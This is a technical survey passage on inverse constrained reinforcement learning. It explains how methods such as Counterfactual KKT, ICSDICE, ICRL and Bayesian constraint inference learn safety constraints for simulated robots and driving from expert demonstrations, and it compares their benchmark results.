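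When several values of θ fit, the learner again guarantees only what holds for all of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) uses the same rule. The rule is sound if the assumed form is right and the demonstrations are local optima, because the true θ is then among the values that fit. For imperfect demonstrations, the program minimises the violation of stationarity and slackness instead of requiring both to hold exactly, and the guarantee no longer applies.

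The reward may also have unknown weights, which the program can solve for along with θ. How much the learner can infer depends on the range of motives these weights allow. In one test, two weights could be negative, so the expert might have wanted the longest path, and the learner could guarantee nothing. With twenty weights that all had to be positive, it recovered the obstacle exactly.

The main experiments used larger problems. In one, a simulated seven-jointed arm had to serve a drink without spilling it, hitting the furniture or crowding the customer. From five human demonstrations in virtual reality, the program solved for 15 parameters in 17 seconds and recovered the true safe and unsafe sets, while the sampling method failed to identify the bar top and cabinet as unsafe. For a simulated drone, the program solved for 23 parameters in 19 seconds from six computer-generated demonstrations.

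To gain this efficiency, the learner needs the dynamics as explicit equations, whereas the sampling method needs only a simulator. Chou and two co-authors also used KKT conditions to learn temporal-logic formulas.

### Counterfactual KKT and ICSDICE

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) drops the requirement for known equations. Its method, Counterfactual KKT, first trains a neural network f̂ to predict the next state from the demonstrated state and action. If the form of the constraint is known, the method then solves a mixed-integer program as before, with f̂ in place of f.

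If the form is unknown, a second neural network ĝ represents the constraint. Zhang and colleagues train it on demonstrated steps with the KKT-informed loss

‖∇L̂‖² + 10 · max(ĝ, 0)² + 0.01 · (λ̃ĝ)² + 0.1 · |ĝ|,

where L̂ is a Lagrangian for a single step. The first three terms penalise violations of stationarity, feasibility and slackness. The last discourages the network from placing every expert state deep inside the safe region. The method does not solve for λ̃ but computes it from ĝ, so that it grows as a state approaches or crosses the boundary. This is a looser test than the real KKT conditions, which link all the steps of a trajectory. Training with the full conditions was numerically unstable.

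Demonstrations contain only permitted behaviour, so the method generates its own examples of forbidden behaviour. In the robot experiments, it takes 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, adds random noise to the actions to make 64 variants, and uses f̂ to predict where each leads. It scores each variant by its reward plus an estimate of future reward from its last state. The estimate keeps a robot from scoring well by lunging forward just before it falls. The method keeps the variants that score higher than the expert's actions and trains ĝ to be positive on average along them.

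The justification is again the 2018 argument. Zhang and colleagues prove that a higher-scoring variant must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is globally optimal and both the dynamics and the estimate of future reward are exact. This half of the method therefore brings back the strong assumption that the KKT conditions had avoided. The training is also stricter than the proof supports, because the proof establishes only that each variant contains at least one violation, without locating it.

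ICSDICE (Quan et al., 2024) applies the same argument to recorded data. It learns offline from fixed datasets, whereas online neural methods try out policies and may break the constraint while doing so. ICSDICE uses expert demonstrations and a second dataset from policies that may have violated the constraint. From these it constructs a distribution of behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's, which it uses to identify unsafe regions. The second dataset must be collected beforehand, which could be dangerous with a real robot. However, its examples are recorded behaviour, while those in Counterfactual KKT are a model's predictions about actions the expert never took.

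| Method | Dynamics | Reward | Form of the constraint | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper trajectories (2018) | known, at least as a simulator | known | cells of a grid | expert only |
| KKT program (2020) | known equations | known, or known up to its weights | known, such as boxes | expert only |
| ICSDICE | unknown | recorded in the data | flexible | expert, plus data that may contain violations |
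| Counterfactual KKT | learned from demonstrations | known and differentiable | flexible (neural network) | expert only |

### Results on mazes and simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues first tested the version with a known form, using one expert trajectory per robot. For a half-cheetah (a two-legged running robot) with a wall at −3, the program estimated the wall's position as −2.98 and ICSDICE estimated −1.23. For a four-legged "ant" with the same wall, the program estimated −2.05 and ICSDICE −3.99, each off by about one unit. Because the program requires every demonstrated state to be permitted, its estimate suggests that the ant never went past −2.05, and the wall cannot be located from a trajectory that stays away from it.

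They then tested the neural version on four two-dimensional mazes, with about 30,000 expert steps each. The other methods also received 7,000 steps that might contain violations. The score was the overlap between the true and inferred unsafe regions divided by their combined area. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71, ICSDICE averaged 0.43, and SMODICE, an imitation method adapted to produce a map, averaged 0.38. Each method's inferred region was the 15% of the maze it rated most dangerous, so the score doesn't measure how well a method estimates the region's size.

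The largest test used five simulated robot tasks. Counterfactual KKT learned from 50,000 expert steps, and the other methods received those plus another 200,000 possibly unsafe steps. The table gives the average number of steps that violated a constraint per 1,000-step episode, over ten training runs.

| Robot | Forbidden | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
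| Ant | combined speed of four joints above 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | foot angle beyond 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | position below −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The half-cheetah result is weak evidence, because the difference of 29 is smaller than the standard deviation across runs for either method. On the speed-limited ant, part of the improvement may come from walking slowly. The reward includes 1 per step for staying upright, so an ant standing still would earn 1,000. Counterfactual KKT earned 1,130 and ICSDICE 1,257, while an ant moving at the speed limit could earn up to 1,500 before penalties for effort. On the walker, SMODICE had fewer violations than either method but earned much less reward.

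The claim to need no unsafe data also applies only to learning the constraint. Zhang and colleagues trained the final robot policies for every method on the second dataset, after removing the steps that the learned constraint marked as unsafe.

They also trained each half of the method separately. With only the generated variants, the network rejected every step in the second dataset, including the safe ones. With only the KKT-informed loss, it was too permissive on four of the five tasks, and on four it ranked safe and unsafe states about as well as chance or worse. So when the form of the constraint is unknown, the optimality conditions usually reveal little about places the expert never visited, and they mainly help by keeping the network from forbidding everything.

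### When the learned dynamics are wrong

An error in f̂ can change the inferred constraint. Suppose the expert in the wall example reaches x by pushing with force a = x and incurs an effort penalty of a²/4. At 6, moving slightly further would increase the reward at a rate of 8 and the penalty at a rate of 3, which leaves a multiplier of 5. If extra force moves the expert only half as far under f̂ as it really does, the learner calculates a penalty rate of 6 and a multiplier of 2, but still infers a wall at 6. If f̂ gives extra force less than 0.375 of its true effect, the calculated penalty rate exceeds the reward rate, so effort alone is enough to explain why the expert went no further, and the learner infers no wall.

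Zhang and colleagues prove that, for small errors of this kind in the mixed-integer version, the recovered parameters change at most roughly in proportion to the change in the weights of f̂. This bound requires every constraint to be clearly active or clearly inactive, so it does not cover the point at which the wall disappears. It also does not apply to the neural version, where f̂ must predict the results of actions the expert never took.

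The evidence for that version comes from checking the variants against the true constraints. On each of the five robot tasks, at least 92% of the variants that the method kept contained a real violation. The share of unsafe states in these variants was 1.3 to 3.8 times as high as in the second dataset. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the kept variants with the rejected ones, so the effect of the reward test cannot be separated from that of adding large random noise to a robot's actions.

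## Neural constraint learning in simulated robots, and whether reward inference does as well

The greedy algorithm needs a list of cells to choose from, and the methods that use optimality conditions need equations of motion or a learned substitute. A walking robot has too many states to list, and its motion changes abruptly each time a foot hits the ground. But a simulator can run the robot as often as a learner needs, and Malik, Anwar and two colleagues relied on this in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, posted in 2020 and presented in 2021 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their method trains a neural network to classify which steps the constraint allows, using only demonstrations, a known reward and a simulator. Later authors use the paper's title, shortened to ICRL, for the whole approach.

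### A network that rates every step

The network takes a state and an action and outputs a rating ζ(s, a) between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the constraint allows that step. The rating of a trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the ratings of its steps, so a single step rated near 0 brings the product close to 0.

Scobee and Sastry's likelihood gives forbidden trajectories a probability of exactly zero. Malik and colleagues replace this yes-or-no test with ζ, so the average log-likelihood of N demonstrations becomes

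L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [β R(τᵢ) + log ζ(τᵢ)] − log Σ_τ exp(β R(τ)) ζ(τ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and the last sum covers every possible trajectory (it is an integral if states are continuous). Nobody can compute that sum for a robot. Training needs only the gradient, however, which is the direction in which to change the weights, and the gradient has a simpler form:

∇L = (average of ∇log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇log ζ(τ) over the current policy's trajectories).

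The current policy is the maximum-entropy policy under the constraint learned so far. The learner can estimate the second average by running this policy in the simulator, so it does not need the transition probabilities.

Each update raises the ratings of what the expert does and lowers the ratings of what the policy does. Where the two behave alike, the changes cancel. In the earlier example, three routes have rewards of −1, −2 and −3, and the expert always takes the middle one. If all the ratings start equal, the policy takes the routes 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Each route's log rating changes in proportion to the expert's share minus the policy's share, which is −0.67 for the short route, +0.76 for the middle one and −0.09 for the long one. The network therefore mainly penalizes the short route, as the greedy algorithm does.

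It also shares that algorithm's main weakness. The push against the long route is small but never changes sign, so with enough training the likelihood alone would forbid that route too. To discourage needless constraints, Malik and colleagues add a regulariser,

−δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|,

summed over the expert's and the policy's trajectories, which penalises every rating below 1. It does the job of the greedy algorithm's stopping threshold, and someone likewise has to choose its weight δ. They used 0.5 or 0.6.

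### Training a policy inside the loop

To run the current policy, the learner must first find it, and this is a constrained problem of its own:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J(π) + (1/β) H(π) − λ (E[1 − ζ(τ)] − α).

J(π) is the policy's expected reward, H(π) is its entropy (a measure of randomness), 1 − ζ(τ) is the cost of a trajectory and α is the budget. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts the policy to increase this expression, while the multiplier λ rises when the expected cost exceeds the budget and falls otherwise.

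Malik and colleagues aim for hard constraints, but the network's output never reaches 1. Every trajectory therefore has some cost, and a budget of zero would rule out every policy. They describe using a very small budget instead.

The entropy term is meant to make the trained policy match the maximum-entropy model from which the gradient is derived. But the term's weight was 0.0 in every experiment, according to the paper's list of settings. In effect, the policies maximised reward alone within the constraint, and the gradient was an approximation.

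Training a policy is slow, so the learner updates the network up to ten times before it retrains the policy. After the first of these updates, the policy is out of date. The learner corrects for this by giving each sampled step the weight

ω(s, a) = ζ_new(s, a) / ζ_old(s, a).

If a step's rating has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, the step counts half as much, because a policy trained under the new ratings would take it less often. This is called importance weighting.

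The weights become unreliable once the ratings have changed a lot, so the learner stops updating early if the estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, in either direction, passes a limit. One of the two estimates, twice the logarithm of the average trajectory weight, is faulty as published. It is supposed to be an upper bound, but if the network halves its rating of every trajectory, the maximum-entropy policy stays the same and the divergence is zero, while the formula gives −1.4. The check is therefore better treated as a rule of thumb. It still helped on one of the simulated robots, where results got worse when Malik and colleagues removed either the weights or the early stopping.

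### The first experiments

Their simplest test, from 2021, was a track on an 11 × 11 grid. The agent was meant to circle the track clockwise, and it received a reward of 3 each time it moved onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. An agent trained only on this reward moved on and off one of these tiles repeatedly, and earned more than the expert, which circled the track as intended. The learner had to infer from a single 200-step demonstration that moving back and forth was forbidden.

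The other tests used the half-cheetah and the ant, simulated robots that Zhang and colleagues also used later. The half-cheetah's state has 18 numbers and the ant's has 113. Both robots earned reward for distance covered in any direction, and moving backward was easier for both. Malik and colleagues placed a forbidden region behind them, at positions below −3, and ended an episode in the true environment as soon as the robot entered it. They used 10 expert demonstrations for the half-cheetah and 45 for the ant.

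Malik and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. One trained an ordinary classifier to tell the expert's trajectories from those of an agent without the constraint. The other adapted GAIL, a well-known imitation method, by adding log ζ(s, a) to the known reward, so that steps with low ratings carried a large penalty. The classifier did much worse than the other methods. The GAIL version matched the full method on all three tasks, and both reached the expert's level. The GAIL version fell behind only when the learned constraints were transferred to other robot bodies.

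So the first experiments already left it unclear what the constrained inner problem was adding on the original task.

### A common benchmark

Researchers at first mostly tested their methods in environments they had made themselves. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a shared set of tests. It contains five robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, each with a limit on its horizontal position. The half-cheetah, ant and walker must stay above −3, and the swimmer must stay below 0.5. The fifth, a pendulum on a cart, must stay above −0.015, although it earns more reward further to the left.

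The benchmark also includes a driving task built from HighD, a set of recordings of traffic on German highways. Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into 3,041 scenes. The agent controls one car in a scene, and the other cars follow their recorded paths. In one version the agent must stay below 40 metres per second, and in another it must stay at least 20 metres from other cars.

The experts in all these tests are trained agents, even on the highway. Nobody knows which constraints the recorded drivers were following, so nobody could check constraints inferred from their driving. Liu and colleagues instead trained agents with a known constraint and kept the episodes that obeyed it. The recorded traffic makes the surroundings realistic, but the benchmark does not test whether a method can infer constraints from human demonstrations.

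It measures the feasible reward, which is what an agent earns before its first violation in an episode, and the violation rate, which is the share of episodes with at least one violation. Both are necessary because a robot that doesn't move will never violate a constraint, while a reckless one may earn a lot just before violating one.

The table gives the average feasible reward over 100 test episodes, with the violation rate in brackets. "Penalty" is the GAIL-based method and "constraint" is the method of Malik and colleagues. "Distribution", which Liu and colleagues introduced, learns a range of plausible constraints instead of a single one.

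| Task | Penalty | Constraint | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,480 (0%) | 3,020 (40%) | 3,810 (0%) |
| Ant | 7,210 (0%) | 8,550 (0%) | 13,700 (2%) |
| Pendulum | 0.85 (100%) | 1.02 (73%) | 6.64 (39%) |
| Walker | 28 (0%) | 127 (19%) | 93 (7%) |
| Swimmer | 578 (42%) | 64 (88%) | 191 (59%) |
| Driving, speed limit | −19.3 (14%) | 0.97 (31%) | −0.90 (24%) |
| Driving, distance limit | −17.0 (19%) | 2.15 (41%) | 4.60 (31%) |

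No method was best everywhere, and on the pendulum and the swimmer every method broke the limit in at least 39% of episodes. Each limit applied to only a single coordinate, so constraint inference was far from solved even in a simple form. On the highway, the penalty method had the fewest violations, but its policy drove so badly that its reward was strongly negative. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that adding penalties directly to the reward can produce much worse policies.

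They also spoiled some of the half-cheetah's demonstrations by mixing random actions into the expert's behaviour, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. The penalty method and the plain classifier degraded most. Malik and colleagues' method degraded least, although it too got much worse at 80%. At that point the evidence seemed to favour keeping an explicit constraint and its multiplier.

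### When the multiplier is redundant

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) challenged that view in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They begin with a form of the problem that Kim and colleagues had published in 2023 for constraints shared by several tasks:

max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

Here π_E is the expert's policy and J(π, r − λc) is the expected total reward under π minus λ times the expected total cost. The expression is the expert's value of J minus that of another policy π. Since π can be the expert's own policy, the minimum over π is never above zero. If it equals zero, no policy has a higher J than the expert's, and the cost and its weight λ together explain the expert's behaviour.

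This problem has three levels: a cost function, a multiplier and a policy. The theorem of Hugessen and colleagues removes the middle one. Suppose that whenever the learner may choose a cost function c, it may also choose λc for any λ ≥ 0. Then the problem has the same optimal value as

max over c, min over π: J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c).

The first problem includes every case of the second, since λ can be 1, so its optimum is at least as high. For any c and λ in the first problem, the second includes the function λc, so its optimum is also at least as high, and the two optima are equal. For example, a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a multiplier of 1. The multiplier matters when the cost function is fixed, but a learner that chooses the function can also choose its scale.

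The second half of the theorem shows that any solution ordinary inverse reinforcement learning finds for the correction to the known reward also solves the constraint problem. It assumes that rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same fixed features, and that the set of policies is compact, which lets the proof swap the maximum and the minimum. The weights in this half may have either sign, so the "cost" might be a bonus in some places. Hugessen and colleagues recommend keeping the cost positive in practice, so that it can only discourage the agent.

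The theorem does not cover the network of Malik and colleagues, because the costs it outputs cannot exceed 1. If a forbidden shortcut gains 2 in reward, a penalty of 1 still leaves a gain of 1, so the agent takes the shortcut. The learner therefore needs either a multiplier on the costs or a network with unbounded outputs.

Unbounded outputs can make training unstable, so Hugessen and colleagues tried two remedies. The basic version clips the cost to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards, which technically breaks the theorem's condition. The other leaves the cost unbounded but penalizes its square along the expert's trajectories, where the cost should be zero. Their full version combines the squared penalty with two further changes. It estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, because the reward stays fixed during training while the cost keeps changing, and it periodically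 resets the last layer of the cost estimator so that the estimator can adapt to those changes.

### The comparison on five robots

Hugessen and colleagues tested this on the benchmark's five MuJoCo robots, with five training runs per robot and five million simulator steps per run. They scaled each robot's feasible reward by the expert's and compared the methods on four summary statistics, including the mean and the median.

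The full version beat the method of Malik and colleagues by a statistically significant margin on all four statistics for feasible reward and on three of the four for violation rate. The basic version had significantly fewer violations on three of the four, and its feasible reward was higher, but not always significantly. Most of the full version's improvement over the basic one came from the squared penalty.

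The results for individual robots were less clear. On three of the five, at least one version earned clearly higher feasible reward than the constraint method, with a similar violation rate. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped on both measures.

They then used the benchmark's half-cheetah demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories violated the constraint. The older penalty method earned no feasible reward at any of these levels, which fits the earlier finding. But the full version earned more on average than the constraint method at all three levels, significantly so at 20%, and both methods had violation rates near zero. So the older method's fragility probably came from how it computed and trained its penalty, not from the lack of a multiplier.

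The near-zero rates are surprising because, in the original benchmark, the same constraint method broke the half-cheetah's limit in 40% of episodes even with clean demonstrations. Differences between single sets of runs on these robots deserve little weight.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of dropping the multiplier from the effect of changing the algorithm. Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), whereas the constraint method used PPO. They tried to run the constraint method with SAC too, but none of six combinations of learning rates worked consistently across the robots. They therefore conclude that reward inference can compete with constraint methods, not that it is always better.

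A follow-up by the same group, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, applied the method to small robot cars in a simulator called Duckietown. The known reward was for speed, and the learner had to infer from an automatic expert's demonstrations that cars stay in the right-hand lane. On a large loop, the learned correction nearly doubled the time in the lane compared with the speed reward alone. Two other agents, one with a hand-designed reward and one that learned its whole reward, stayed in the lane but hardly moved forward. The best simulated policy also made a few successful turns on a real robot. The experiment supports learning only the missing part of a reward, but it does not show whether the multiplier helps, because the group did not run a method with one here.

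### A penalty of 3 in a new task

All these robots had the same task before and after learning. In a new task, a penalty may no longer deter what a prohibition would still rule out, as the earlier example of the shortcut and detour showed. Suppose the expert took the detour although a shortcut through a forbidden cell would have gained 2, and the learner therefore put a penalty of 3 on that cell. If the shortcut gained more than 3 in a new task, the penalty would not be enough to keep the learner out of the cell.

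If the same shortcut gains 5 in the new task, it still gains 2 after the penalty, so the agent takes it. An agent that instead treats the cell's cost of 3 as a constraint, with a budget of zero, solves for a new multiplier. Any multiplier above 5/3 raises the cell's penalty above 5, so the agent takes the detour.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this point formally in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They compare two learners. The first, which corresponds to the method of Hugessen and colleagues, finds a reward correction Δr that makes the expert optimal under r + Δr. The second, which corresponds to the method of Malik and colleagues, finds a cost function that makes the expert optimal under the original reward r and a constraint.

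Their first result favours the correction. In an environment with finitely many states, a learner can ask what any action leads to and what the expert would do in any state. Up to logarithmic factors, the numbers of such queries that are enough for accuracy ε are

4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) for the correction, and

γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) for the constraint,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest reward and σ depends on the problem. The second has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9.

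The constraint learner must also determine which actions would have earned more than the expert's, because those are the only ones the constraint has to rule out. If an action would have earned only slightly more, a small error can reverse the decision, so σ grows as the smallest such difference shrinks. These upper bounds show how many queries are enough for each learner, but they don't prove that the constraint learner needs more. In four small grids where Yue and colleagues ran both, the correction did converge faster.

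### What transfer preserves

The second result favours the constraint. Some actions would earn more than the expert's behaviour in both the old task and the new one, but the true constraint forbids them in both. Yue and colleagues prove that if the constraint is hard, a cost function learned accurately in the old task will also rule out these actions in the new one. A hard constraint sets the cost budget to zero, so the agent may not incur any cost, however much it would gain. The guarantee does not cover forbidden places that the expert in the old task had no reason to enter.

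The correction has no such guarantee, and a second theorem gives conditions under which it leads to a violation. In the old task, the correction leaves the forbidden action worse than the expert's by some margin. If the new task improves the forbidden action relative to the alternatives by more than that margin, the agent takes it. In the shortcut example, the penalty of 3 leaves the shortcut only 1 worse than the detour, and the new task improves it by 3. In the paper's worked example, an agent in a grid of ten cells can reach a goal worth 10 by going up through a forbidden cell or by stepping right and going round it. With a discount factor of 0.7 and a correction of −3 on the forbidden cell, going up is worth 1.9 and going right is worth 2.4. In the new task, the goal is worth 20 and movement in some cells is partly random. Going up is now worth 6.8 and going right only 4.0, so the agent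 enters the forbidden cell. It would do so even without the randomness, since going right would then be worth only 4.8.

They saw the same pattern in their four grids. After learning, they raised the goal's reward from 1 to 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid, and doubled the chance of random moves. In these new versions, the corrections led to violations, while the cost functions led to safe policies that earned about as much as the expert. On the half-cheetah, they raised the reward by 10% and added noise to the robot's observations. The correction again failed to prevent violations, and the cost function did better. However, they used only three training runs and the basic version of Hugessen and colleagues' method, not the stronger full version.

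Forbidding everything the expert did not do is an easy way to achieve safety but can reduce reward, so Yue and colleagues also study how much reward is lost when a learned cost function is transferred to a new environment. They prove that the loss is small if the two environments have similar dynamics and the learned cost is nearly right for the new reward. The proof assumes policies random enough to visit every permitted state with some minimum frequency.

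### Using the learned penalty as a constraint

Yue and colleagues add the correction to the new reward unchanged, whereas their constrained agent solves for a new multiplier. Their comparison therefore varies both how the function is learned and how the new agent uses it. Hugessen and colleagues had argued that these can be separated, because a function learned by reward inference can serve as the cost in a constrained problem, where it gets a new multiplier. In the shortcut example, the cell's learned penalty of 3 becomes a cost of 3, and the agent stays out of the cell.

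A short calculation supports them, at least on safety. Suppose the expert is optimal under r − c, and the agent makes any single departure from the expert's behaviour before going back to following it. If the departure would gain 2 in reward, it must add at least 2 in cost, or the expert would not be optimal. The learned function therefore assigns extra cost to every departure that would have increased reward, and the safety guarantee of Yue and colleagues rests on this property.

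Reward inference may also assign cost to departures that would not have increased the reward, since the expert remains optimal either way. A small unnecessary cost does little harm as a penalty, but as a hard constraint it bans the behavior and could rule out the best route in the new task. Yue and colleagues exclude such costs by definition, which is part of why their learner needs extra samples. A neural network adds a practical difficulty because it will give slightly positive costs to many harmless steps. Someone then has to choose a small budget above zero, and the right choice depends on the scale of the cost function, which reward inference can make arbitrarily large or small.

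Neither paper shows how much this matters, because neither reports an experiment in which a learner infers a correction without a multiplier and a new agent then uses that correction as a constraint.

With soft constraints, the size of the cost matters for both approaches. Yue and colleagues show that a transferred cost function still does better than a correction when only the reward changes. In one grid, they raised the goal's value from 1 to 2 in steps. The correction became unsafe at 1.6, while the cost function stayed safe throughout.

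A change in the environment's dynamics can also make the learned cost function fail. Suppose the true cost of a cell is 1 and the budget is 0.8 (ignoring a discount that affects every number equally). The expert avoids the cell, and a learned cost of 0.85 explains this just as well as the true cost. In a new environment, the agent's attempts to enter the cell succeed only 90% of the time. The expected learned cost of an attempt is then 0.765, which is within the budget, but the expected true cost is 0.9, which exceeds it. The new agent therefore takes a route that the expert's constraint forbids. Learning a new multiplier does not help, because the route already satisfies the learned constraint.

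## Soft and Bayesian constraints for demonstrators who sometimes break the rule

Suppose half of all drivers cut across a certain bend to save time. The council then paints a solid line there, and only 5 of the next 100 drivers cross it. The line matters, but a hard constraint cannot represent it. Scobee and Sastry's likelihood is zero if any demonstration breaks the constraint, so their learner would reject a ban on crossing. The chance constraints of McPherson and colleagues also fail, because they must permit the greatest risk that any demonstration took, and a driver who crosses on purpose takes a risk close to 1.

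A soft constraint with a budget of 0.05 expected crossings per trip fits the data well. These 100 trips are about 3 × 10²¹ times as probable under a crossing rate of 5% as under the old rate of 50%. In the maximum-entropy model, this budget corresponds to a penalty λ on crossing, which multiplies the odds of crossing by e^−λ. Drivers used to cross half the time, so crossing and staying in lane had equal reward, and the odds were 1 to 1. A penalty of ln 19, or about 2.9, lowers the odds to the observed 1 to 19.

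### Learning a cost from the expert's average

In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2023) present what they believe is the first method for learning soft constraints. In their example, energy use must average no more than 3 units across trajectories.

The method assumes a known reward r and a fixed budget ε, and learns a single cost function c. Write J(π, c) for the expected total cost of policy π. The learner keeps a list of policies and alternates between two steps:

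- Policy step: find the policy π with the highest J(π, r) among those with J(π, c) ≤ ε, and add it to the list.
- Cost step: choose c to make the cheapest policy on the list as costly as possible, while keeping the expert's cost J(π_E, c) ≤ ε.

On the bend, the cost starts at zero, so the first policy crosses on every trip. The drivers cross 0.05 times per trip on average, so with a budget of 0.05, the cost step can raise the cost of a crossing to 1. The best policy within the budget then crosses on 5% of trips, as the drivers do.

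Gaurav and colleagues prove that the exact alternation ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the expert. They assume that rewards are non-negative, that there are finitely many policies, and that no other policy earns exactly the expert's expected reward. But the theorem does not guarantee that the learned constraint is the right one. The proof uses a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the expert just meets the budget. This amounts to the rule "earn no more than the expert did", which reproduces the expert's trajectories even if the expert was following a different rule, such as one about lines on the road.

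The exact cost step is hard to compute, so the working algorithm simplifies it and gives up the guarantee. It trains a neural network c to minimise

−J(mixture, c) + w · max(0, J(π_E, c) − ε),

where the mixture is a weighted average of the policies on the list and w is a fixed weight. The first term raises the cost of what earlier policies did. The second takes effect only when the expert's average cost exceeds the budget, and then pulls that cost down. Gaurav and colleagues also tried a Lagrange multiplier in place of the fixed weight, but it oscillated. The share of demonstrations that satisfied the learned constraint rose at first and later fell.

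Someone still has to choose the budget ε. Any positive value would work if costs were unbounded, because scaling the cost and the budget together leaves the constraint unchanged. But the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far the cost can be scaled. Suppose the budget for the bend is 0.1. A crossing can cost at most 1, so the best policy crosses on 10% of trips, twice as often as the drivers. To exclude that policy, the learner has to put a cost on ordinary driving as well. If each trip without a crossing costs about 0.053, the drivers' average cost reaches 0.1 and the best policy crosses on 5% of trips, as they do. This corrects the behaviour but marks harmless driving as costly. Gaurav and colleagues saw a similar effect in two grids, where the learner assigned high costs to more states and actions when they raised the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and then 5.99.

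### Simulated control and recorded traffic

They compared their method with the GAIL-based method ("penalty") and Malik and colleagues' method ("constraint"), the two neural methods from the first experiments on simulated robots. The table gives the mean squared error between the learned and true costs, averaged over five training runs. The ant and half-cheetah had to stay above −1, a tighter limit than the −3 Malik and colleagues used.

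| Task | Penalty | Constraint | Soft constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid, layout A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 7 × 7 grid, layout B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Pole on a cart, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Pole on a cart, stay near the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The soft-constraint policies also visited states and actions in proportions closer to the expert's on five of the six tasks, though sometimes only by a small margin. The exception was the half-cheetah, where the method of Malik and colleagues imitated the expert better despite its much worse cost map. Gaurav and colleagues mostly kept that method's original settings and suggest the method may need more careful tuning for each constraint.

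In the first grid, the error in the learned cost fell from 0.08 to 0.02 when 10% of moves went in a random direction, probably because the agent visited more states. At 50%, the error was back to 0.08, and the learned policy imitated the expert much less closely.

The shared benchmark had used trained agents on the HighD highways, but Gaurav and colleagues then learned from 100 of the recorded trajectories. These demonstrations are realistic, but there is no known true constraint to compare the results with. All three methods inferred that faster cars must keep a larger gap. At 20 metres per second, the required distance between the two cars' centres was 60–80 metres. Near 40 metres per second, it was 125–150 metres for the soft constraint and 160–180 metres for the other two methods, which also marked more of the drivers' own behaviour as costly.

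On a second set of recordings, ExiD, the task was to change lanes with no other cars nearby. Only the soft-constraint method learned a sensible cost, which discouraged steering away from the target lane when the car was far from it. This is a weak test of constraint inference, because a driver who wants to reach a lane already has little reason to steer away from it.

### A probability for each possible constraint

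An agent that learns the soft constraint will also cross the line on 5% of trips. An engineer may prefer that the agent learn the rule and treat the five crossings as lapses. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) presents a way to do this that returns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single estimate.

As Liu and colleagues describe the method, each hypothesis has two parts: a set C of forbidden states, and a penalty λ for entering them. Bayes' rule gives

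P(C, λ | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | C, λ) · P(C, λ).

The last factor is the prior, the learner's belief before seeing any data. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the expert's individual actions under the causal-entropy model. Computing it requires only state-action pairs, so Papadimitriou and colleagues can use fragments of trajectories.

A finite penalty makes a violation unlikely rather than impossible. Suppose ten demonstrations use the middle of the three routes with rewards −1, −2 and −3, and an eleventh uses the short one. An absolute ban on the short route would give these data zero probability. A penalty of about 3 fits best and makes them roughly 3,000 times as probable as they would be with no constraint. The forbidden set is separate from the penalty, so a new agent can still treat the short route as off limits, however much it would gain by taking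 it.

A grid of 100 cells has about 10³⁰ possible constraint sets, too many to check, so the method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way to sample from a distribution without listing its members. Papadimitriou and Brown describe such a sampler for a later version of the method in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024). At each step, the sampler picks a feature at random and proposes either to switch it between permitted and forbidden or to use a new penalty. It then compares the likelihood of the data before and after the change. With a flat prior, a sampler of this kind usually accepts any change that makes the data more likely, and accepts a change that makes them half as likely half the time. After many steps, the share of samples that forbid a feature estimates the probability that the feature is forbidden.

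The three routes show what this adds to a single estimate. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose bans are absolute, only the short and long routes might be banned, and all four combinations of banned and allowed routes are equally likely at first.

| Demonstrations of the middle route | Probability that the short route is banned | Probability that the long route is banned | Most probable set |
|---|---|---|---|
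| 1 | 77% | 57% | both banned |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 96% | both banned |

The most probable set is the same in both rows, although one demonstration provides almost no evidence about the long route. The greedy algorithm's stopping rule doesn't reflect this difference either, because it ignores the number of demonstrations. With the full distribution, an engineer can ask for more demonstrations where the probability is near 50%, or have a robot avoid any cell with more than, say, a 5% chance of being forbidden. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose both uses, which they call active learning and robust policy optimisation.

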